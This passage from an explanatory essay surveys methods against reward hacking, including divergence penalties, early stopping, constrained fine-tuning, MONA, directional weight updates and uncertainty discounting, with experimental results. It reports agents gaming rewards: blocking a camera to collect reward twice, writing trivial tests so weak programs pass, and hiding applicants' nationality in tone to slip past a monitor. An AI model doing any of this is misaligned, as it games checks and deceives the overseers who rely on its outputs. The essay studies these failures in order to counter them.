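Both penalties prevented the collapse that followed unrestricted optimisation, without removing any actions. The chi-squared penalty achieved about 86 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in the insulin task but only 11 percent in the pandemic task, because a policy that stays close to an ordinary pandemic response can't be much better than one. In a language-model task, where the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, scoring 16.94 to 16.81.

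These results somewhat overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because the table reports results for the penalty size that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure true reward can't choose the size this way. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests a size based on the correlation between proxy and true reward, but the designer would have to estimate that too. Their penalty did perform well over a wider range of sizes than the usual penalty, so a poor estimate matters less.

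### Stopping before the proxy fails

If optimisation helps at first and harms later, a designer can stop early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids, branching trees and random worlds. They mixed pairs of random reward functions to create proxies at different distances from the true objective. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is in practice.

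They explain the pattern with the same geometry as the hackability results, in which each policy is a point and each objective is a direction. If the proxy and the true objective point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction improves both. Eventually training reaches the edge of the set of possible policies and has to move along it, which may still raise the proxy score while lowering the true value.

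This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose again that the proxy is x and the true objective is x + y, which puts them 45 degrees apart. Any step within 45 degrees of the proxy's direction then won't lower the true objective. If training reaches an edge where y falls by two units for each unit x rises, that edge runs about 63 degrees away from the proxy's direction. Training should stop there, because continuing would lower the true objective by one unit for each unit of x gained. To apply this rule, the designer only needs to know the largest angle the true objective could make with the proxy.

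Karwowski and colleagues proved that early stopping can avoid the fall in true reward, and it did so in all their tests. But it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, because a rule that is safe for every possible true objective within a given angle of the proxy stops too soon for most of them. It isn't clear how to measure that angle for a large language model.

Constrained fine-tuning, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the stopping point by experiment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. In this version, researchers first train several agents to maximise the proxy without a KL penalty and score their outputs with a gold model. They record the proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall, called the proxy point, and keep the most cautious value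 across the runs. They then train a new agent to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the target.

This is satisficing with a rule for choosing among the acceptable policies. If quality starts to fall at a proxy score of 0.7, the agent aims for 0.7 and has no reason to go higher. Unlike Arbital's broom, it also has a reason to prefer a familiar way of reaching the target. But the designer needs a trustworthy measure of quality to find that score, and an agent that games the proxy in a new way could reach 0.7 without producing good work.

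### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Designers can also limit optimisation across time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address gaming that takes more than one step, such as disabling a sensor now to earn an undeserved reward later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later point. MONA strengthens it only according to

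reward for this step + an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be

The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that seem sensible to the overseer in advance. If a step makes later gaming possible for reasons the overseer can't see, the later reward never reinforces the step. This limits which multi-step strategies the agent can learn in training, without restricting the actions it can take.

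One experiment used a grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole for a reward of 1, and the camera would then end the game. Each step lost the agent 0.01. If it first pushed a box in front of the camera, the game didn't end and it could collect the reward twice. Even if this took 12 extra steps, the agent would lose only 0.12 and gain 1. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera. The MONA agent put one box in the hole, because blocking the camera earned neither an immediate reward nor approval.

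The other two experiments trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automated judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor programs that passed them. With the same rewards, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a separate set of good ones.

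In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

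Looking more steps ahead during training made gaming more likely in the camera experiment, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's judgements were unreliable. Even with very noisy judgements, Farquhar and colleagues could find a number of steps that gave good performance without gaming, but a designer without access to the true reward would find it harder to choose one.

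MONA fails if approval depends on what happens after a step. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model that read the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to influence that copy through tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks good in advance, which excludes much of the information that makes reinforcement learning powerful.

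It also does nothing to prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that listed the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but a single action, such as sending an email or deleting a database, may be harmful however closely the overseer looks. They also give no guarantee against longer schemes, because an agent might begin one for unrelated reasons.

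The drawback is that MONA agents can't easily learn good strategies that people don't understand. The best-known example is "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts later considered it brilliant, but they first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. MONA can still outperform people to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

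### Limiting what training can change

Some recent methods weaken optimisation inside the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights change. They then train it with rewards, but discard the parts of each update that point in other directions. The model can still produce any text, but training can change its weights in fewer ways.

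A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward reached nearly 0.9 within about 50 updates. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole, at its peak and after one and two passes through the data.

| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
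| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All of these runs included a small KL penalty, which evidently didn't prevent gaming on its own. Ordinary training would have kept most of its true performance if the researchers had stopped it at its peak, but they could find that peak only by testing without the loophole. Using trusted directions removed the need to stop at the right moment. Allowing more directions raised the peak but let gaming begin sooner. This is a preliminary study of one small model and one kind of loophole, and the method requires examples that don't contain the loophole.

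*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward when several value estimates disagree or annotators give different scores. This cut gaming by up to 93.6 percent in small simulated environments, where the annotators were also simulated. The method assumes that errors in the reward are largest where estimates or annotators disagree, so it would probably do little when everyone sees the same misleading evidence, such as a camera image of a clean floor with dirt hidden under a rug.

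### Safe starting points, lost performance and competition

Most of these methods move the difficulty from writing a good objective to finding behaviour worth staying close to. Human behaviour suits tasks that people already do well, but people make mistakes, and a quantilizer can make those mistakes up to 1/q times as common. There may be no trusted behaviour to copy for a task nobody has done before, such as running a new kind of power grid. An original language model is easier to sample from than a person, but its outputs include harmful things that people have written.

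An action that is safe when a person does it occasionally may also be dangerous when an AI system does it constantly. One trader who sells a falling share does little damage, but thousands of copies of the same agent selling at once could cause a crash. The bound for a single quantilizer doesn't cover this, because the harm from each action then depends on what the other copies do.

Distance from a reference policy is also a poor measure of danger because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, it has no direct connection to how harmful or hard to supervise an action is. An unusual but excellent proof may be far from the reference policy, while a command to delete the wrong folder may be very close to it. They consider restricting actions sensible in familiar, low-risk settings but difficult where there are many ways to reach the same result.

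Restrictions and mild optimisation work well together because blocking only some of the disastrous actions still reduces the risk. In the quantilizer example, suppose the designer blocks nine tenths of the disastrous actions before the agent chooses, so that the base rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With q at 1 percent, the maximum chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions falls from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. An agent that always maximises its proxy score might still choose one of the remaining disastrous actions every time.

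The limit on rare actions applies to good ones too. If a person would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q set to 1 percent would choose it at most once in 10,000. Quantilizing is therefore most useful when good results are fairly common in the base distribution and the agent only needs to produce them more reliably. It is much less useful for discoveries that people would almost never make.

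This loss of performance gives developers a reason to optimise harder than is safe, especially if their competitors do. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose gaming they think developers can usually detect and correct. The pressure may be strongest when customers can see only the proxy. In the programming experiment, the ordinary model scored higher on its own tests but wrote worse programs, so a customer comparing the two models by those scores would have chosen the wrong one.
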